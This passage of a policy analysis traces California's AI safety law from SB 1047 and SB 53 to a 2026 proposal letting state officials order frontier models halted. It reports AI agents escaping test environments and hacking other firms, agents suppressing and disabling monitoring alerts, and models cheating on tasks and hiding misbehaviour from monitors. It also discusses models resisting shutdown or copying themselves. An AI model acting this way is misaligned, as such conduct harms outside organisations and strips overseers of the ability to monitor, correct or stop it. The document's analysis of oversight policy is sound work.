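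The duty to build a shutdown capability was probably never in SB 53, since it is missing from the committee's list of provisions that legislators cut to satisfy the bill's opponents. No one in 2025 had to vote against it. Wiener most likely left it out to stay within the expert group's recommendations, because Newsom would have found it hard to veto a bill that carried out the advice he had commissioned. Neither state's bill, before or after the amendments, gave officials the power to order a shutdown.

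Federal pressure is another possible cause. Newsom's office had announced the expert report in June 2025 under a headline accusing Trump of moving to "decimate" state AI laws. On 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed, Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws he found onerous. Governors who expected a court challenge had a reason to keep their laws light and similar to each other. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise federal rules that are at least as strict, which committee staff thought might help lead to a national incident reporting system.

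But the threat doesn't explain the timing well. Newsom signed SB 53 more than ten weeks before Trump's order, and New York's negotiations had also begun before it. The threat also gives no particular reason to prefer disclosure. One of the main constitutional objections to these laws is that they compel companies to speak, and that objection is stronger against a requirement to publish a safety plan than against a requirement to be able to turn a model off. The expert group had advised that courts were more likely to uphold required disclosures if they were factual and uncontroversial.

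Disclosure had the advantage that the largest developers were already doing much of it, as the Legislature noted in SB 53's findings. Supporting the bill therefore required little of them, so their support is weak evidence of how they would have received a more demanding one. But their existing disclosure does not explain why SB 53 omitted a shutdown requirement, which they had barely contested in 2024.

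## The return of the shutdown power in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' systems. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans". *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) reports that several industry leaders then endorsed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for slower development.

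Newsom responded by reviving the kill switch. Kuang described it as part of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. That is fair if "kill switch" means a developer's duty to build a shutdown capability. By November, though, Newsom's administration was proposing to let state officials order a shutdown, a power that no version of SB 1047 had contained.

### The audit laws and the September order

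In early September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with the expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies. Assembly Bill 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

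Neither law seems to require a developer to give a verifier access. Newsom's office listed mandatory third-party oversight as new in its release on the November proposals, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 1047 would have required audits, but they would have begun before the state's rules for them were due.

On 18 September Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 for further preparatory work on auditing. He also told the agency to consult the Office of Emergency Services and national experts, and to advise him by 16 November on whether certain changes to state law would be feasible and effective:

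- placing verifiers inside large developers' laboratories for periodic audits;
- independent checks on the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies already have to file;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with verifiers confirming on a continuing basis that it works;
- a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report.

The order's item on the kill switch covered the equipment and its testing, but not who could require a company to use it. In that respect, the request matched what SB 1047 would have required in 2024, plus the tests that SB 1047 left out. Two months later, the governor's office described the request more broadly, as covering how "companies and the state" could ensure that dangerous models were shut down.

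The item on incidents addresses what Newsom saw as a gap in SB 53, the disclosure law he had signed a year earlier. He wanted the definition of an incident to include losses of control "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". SB 53 includes a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured.

In 2024, Newsom complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. The preamble to his 2026 order cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and agents that hacked companies, "in some instances undetected for months".

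### The order that officials could issue

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. Newsom released it in Washington two days later, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Four outside experts advised the agency: Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office for a time under President Biden; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the U.S. AI Safety Institute; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI; and Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter. None of the four led the 2025 expert group, which did not discuss a halt power.

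UA.News reported that officials could order a model halted if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. Other outlets add that the developer must have failed to deal with the danger. Saxena wrote that the power would apply when a developer "cannot or will not" contain its system. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a summary in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, also covers both inability and refusal, and gives threats to life and major cyberattacks as examples of grave danger. CalMatters mentions only companies that refuse to act.

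The difference would matter in an emergency. If officials could act only after a company refused, they would have to ask first and wait for an answer, and they would have no power over a company that was trying to shut down its model and failing. The wider version covers that company, but ordering it to do what it cannot do would achieve little unless the order also bound someone who could still act, such as the cloud company whose machines were running the model.

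If a new law kept SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, the July attack on Hugging Face would have fallen well short of it, and officials would have had to rely on the risk of losing human control, which is much harder to define. An agent that escapes a test environment and is caught an hour later was out of control for that hour. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped more than 80 times. Depending on how broadly the law was read, each escape might have justified an order, or perhaps none did. A workable statute would need to be more specific, for example by requiring that the model still be running outside its developer's control.

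The accounts refer only to "state officials", so it is unclear who would sign an order. The choice would affect how much companies and the public trust the order. The head of the Office of Emergency Services answers to the governor, while the Attorney General does not. The same office would investigate after each order, so if it also issued the orders, it would be reviewing its own decisions.

An order would stay in force while a court considered any challenge, so the company would not benefit from delay as it would have under SB 1047.

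In other industries, American courts have allowed shutdowns before a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors halt a surface mine without a prior hearing when they found an imminent danger to the public. But that law defined imminent danger and required a decision within five days when a mine owner asked for temporary relief. A California law with loosely defined grounds for a shutdown and no deadline for a hearing would be easier to challenge in court.

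Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. They might cut a model off from outside networks, or suspend its agents while leaving the chatbot available, and would order a full shutdown only as a last resort. The closest provision in SB 1047 required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when they shut a model down. The new rule would better protect hospitals and banks that depend on a model. It would also make the officials' task harder, since they would have to judge within hours which lesser measure was enough, mostly from information the developer gave them.

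After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, identify lessons and update the state's safety guidance. SB 1047 would not have required such a study.

### What developers would have to demonstrate

Developers would still have first responsibility for containing a problem. They would have to prepare protocols with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access to a model. Independent bodies would test these protocols regularly and check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

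These tests go further than anything in SB 1047. Checking for resistance would probably have seemed excessive to most legislators in 2024. It seems less excessive now because OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta cites this finding in his lawsuit.

The agency acknowledged that disabling models already running on independent servers would be difficult. An official's shutdown order would therefore be no more effective than SB 1047's shutdown duty against copies of an open-weight model held by other people.

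It is less clear which developers the plan would cover. Newsom's office promised baseline standards for "all AI developers", which would address his 2024 complaint that a law covering only the largest models gives people false security. But UA.News describes the standards as binding on major developers of advanced models, and CalMatters mentions the duty to demonstrate a shutdown only for developers of large AI systems. If those accounts are right, the plan's scope is closer to SB 1047's than the press release suggests.

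Several other proposals would restore what legislators cut from SB 1047 or SB 53. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. CalCompute, the proposed public computing cloud, would receive money from a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors.

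The state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence. The agency also suggested that officials might assign evaluations to verifiers, so that companies could not choose their own. Rif Saurous, of the testing nonprofit METR, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them.

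Another proposal addresses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI research, and the state could cap that work if it created a material risk of catastrophe. This would also be a halt power, but it would apply to a kind of research instead of a model that has gone wrong, and SB 1047 had no similar provision.

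| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | The November 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order a model stopped | A judge, after the Attorney General sued | State officials, with court review afterwards |
| Grounds | A violation of the bill | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing human control |
| Extent of the order | Whatever the judge thought appropriate | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
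| When the order ends | When a court lifts it | When the imminent danger has passed |
| Inquiry afterwards | None required | By the Office of Emergency Services |
| Testing the shutdown procedure | Not required | Regular tests by independent bodies |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Limits on automated AI research | None | Disclosure, and a cap if needed |

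In the earlier hypothetical about the water utility, a judge ordered a shutdown 68 hours after the discovery. Under the November plan, an official could have issued an order on Saturday, when the company reported the incident, as much as 52 hours sooner. If the company had waited the full 48 hours to report, the order could have come at most 20 hours sooner. The company had offered to block the model's access to outside networks, and an official bound by the least-restrictive rule would probably have ordered that instead of a full shutdown.

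The real attack on Hugging Face is a harder test of the shutdown power. OpenAI's August technical report and the press coverage of it date the attack to 11–13 July, and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible to 20 July, so no official could have known during the attack which company to order to stop. Verifiers inside the laboratory, and monitoring that the agents could not evade, might have caught the break-out in time, but a shutdown order would not have helped until someone had detected it.

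### The case against OpenAI

Bonta's suit against OpenAI, filed two days before Newsom released the plan, had to rely on laws that contain no provisions on AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conditions that harm a whole community's health or its use of property.

Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", while Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, puts the number of alleged escapes at more than 80. Associated Press quoted his other main claim, that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive because its models cheated on tasks and tried to hide their misbehaviour from monitors. CyberScoop's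 *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accused the company of stonewalling state investigations.

These remain allegations. The argument about conduct may be hard to fit into nuisance law, because Bonta has to show a danger to the public at large and the known victims are particular companies. The argument about deception fits the Unfair Competition Law more easily, but it depends on what OpenAI promised, so a company that had promised less would have been safer from it. SB 53 reduces that advantage by making large developers publish their safety commitments.

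Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits it earned from them. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments, and he is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000. A court might instead count every user the company misled, which would produce a far larger sum. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million for any covered model, without any need to argue over how to count violations.

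The state filed its case 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. That delay is not a fair measure of how fast a court can stop a model, since the attack was over and Bonta's office had to investigate. It does show that lawsuits are best suited to a company's continuing practices. OpenAI replied that it would keep working with Bonta's office on "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry".

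### Stopping models from Washington

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in response and could not restore them until the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* (2026).

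*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) described the restrictions as export controls, which normally govern sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know their legal basis, and the legal technology firm Legion LegalTech sued. The department withdrew the controls completely but reserved the right to reconsider.

Although the order restricted only foreign customers and did not require a shutdown, it led to an 18-day outage for everyone, presumably because Anthropic could not reliably tell which customers were foreign. California could face the same problem, because the least-restrictive rule would limit what an official could order but not what a company had to do to comply. The episode also showed that a developer can withdraw a major model at the government's demand if the model runs on systems the developer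 controls.

The administration generally preferred to ask developers rather than compel them. In early June President Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown in September as a "conspiracy".

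On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so, like the Seoul commitments of 2024, it leaves the decision to stop a model with the company that makes it. Newsom said in November that Trump was "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse".

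A state considering a shutdown would naturally seek expert advice from the federal office that tests AI models, but that office was in poor shape. The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), that the office had no permanent leader, a budget of $10 million a year and a new informal duty to report to the White House. It had also stopped publishing its research.

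Proposals for a federal halt power came from outside the administration. In November, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a roadmap calling for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, mandatory incident reporting, and liability rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) listed the roadmap among the proposals facing the new Congress, in which Democrats will have majorities in both houses.

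California's plan also depends on what Congress does about state laws. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. That could have blocked much of the plan, particularly any power over training. In November Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. A California halt power would probably survive that version. But Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trump could veto any bill the Democrats passed. Newsom invited Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum.

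### Companies, critics and voters

Anthropic welcomed the plan in general terms. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's 2025 expert group, said the company was encouraged by progress on issues like the independent evaluation of models. That praise was unsurprising, since Amodei had proposed mandatory outside testing in June. CalMatters did not quote Cuéllar on shutdown orders. In 2024 Anthropic had worried about overreach even though the state would have had to go to court. An official's order that takes effect before a judge reviews it would raise the same concern more strongly.

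OpenAI's clearest public statement in November was its response to the lawsuit, which supported industry-wide standards but didn't mention a state power to order a halt. Earlier in the year, it had asked policymakers to give the federal testing office more money and support, consistent with the preference for federal regulation it expressed in 2024. Google and Meta, which opposed SB 1047, signed the September accord. Signing did not commit either company to accept orders from a state, and it did not mean that any of the six signatories endorsed California's plan.

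In *Newsom: Call a Special Session on AI Safety*, the campaign AI Special Session asks lawmakers to pass all the recommendations and go further by capping automated AI research immediately. It objects to the agency's statement, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign argues that the technology moves faster than government, so by the time a danger is clear it may be too late for a cap to work.

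That argument has some force, because a standby power is useful only if officials can tell when to use it, and they do not yet know how much computing power companies use for automated research. But the argument also supports the disclosure rule, which would give officials that information without requiring the state to guess at a limit. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of SB 53 first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes the underlying difficulty as an evidence dilemma. Acting too early can entrench policies that do not work, and acting late can leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 dealt with this by trusting companies to design their own precautions and report on them. The November plan would have the state set the standards.

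The plan is also narrow. It covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination by automated systems, job losses or harm to children. Its authors replied that a body of licensed auditors would make it easier to test models for those harms later.

In an NBC exit poll in the November elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. This is poor evidence of support for a halt power. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for reasons such as electricity prices, and a voter who cared strongly about AI might have wanted less regulation. The result does suggest that legislators had more reason to pay attention to AI than in 2024, when the polls on SB 1047 mostly measured reactions to descriptions of a bill.

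### The draft legislation and the December calendar

On 23 November Newsom told the Sacramento Press Club that his administration had turned the recommendations into draft legislation. He wanted quick action on AI and wildfire liability in the last weeks of his term. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) quoted his view that the next administration would "land that plane", but five or six months later, and that "we'd be better off getting them done in the next 30 days". Since the new Legislature does not convene until 7 December, lawmakers would have had little more than two weeks, until 23 December, to approve a power that no state had ever given its officials.

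Newsom's plans had become more modest by 1 December. He said at a Politico event in San Francisco that he would issue an executive order the following week "amplifying" the drafts, so that agencies could "hit the ground running" once the laws passed. He now expected that to happen within a few months. An executive order can prepare agencies for a halt power, but creating that power requires legislation.

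Four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, he said, without naming them. *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (Wolffe, 2026) described related proposals by two senators. Josh Becker has a bill on the pace of AI development, and McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Neither proposal, as Wolffe described it, includes a shutdown order. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will not be in the state legislature to propose one, because he won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in November. He has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

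Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, a former state Attorney General, supports the idea more explicitly than any company does. He called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and said he would work quickly with the Legislature to put "real shutdown authority into the law". He has not said who should hold that authority or what should trigger it.

A special session would let a law take effect sooner than the ordinary calendar allows. Newsom has said he is willing to call one if legislative leaders agree, but Wolffe thought the decision would more likely fall to Becerra after he takes office on 4 January.
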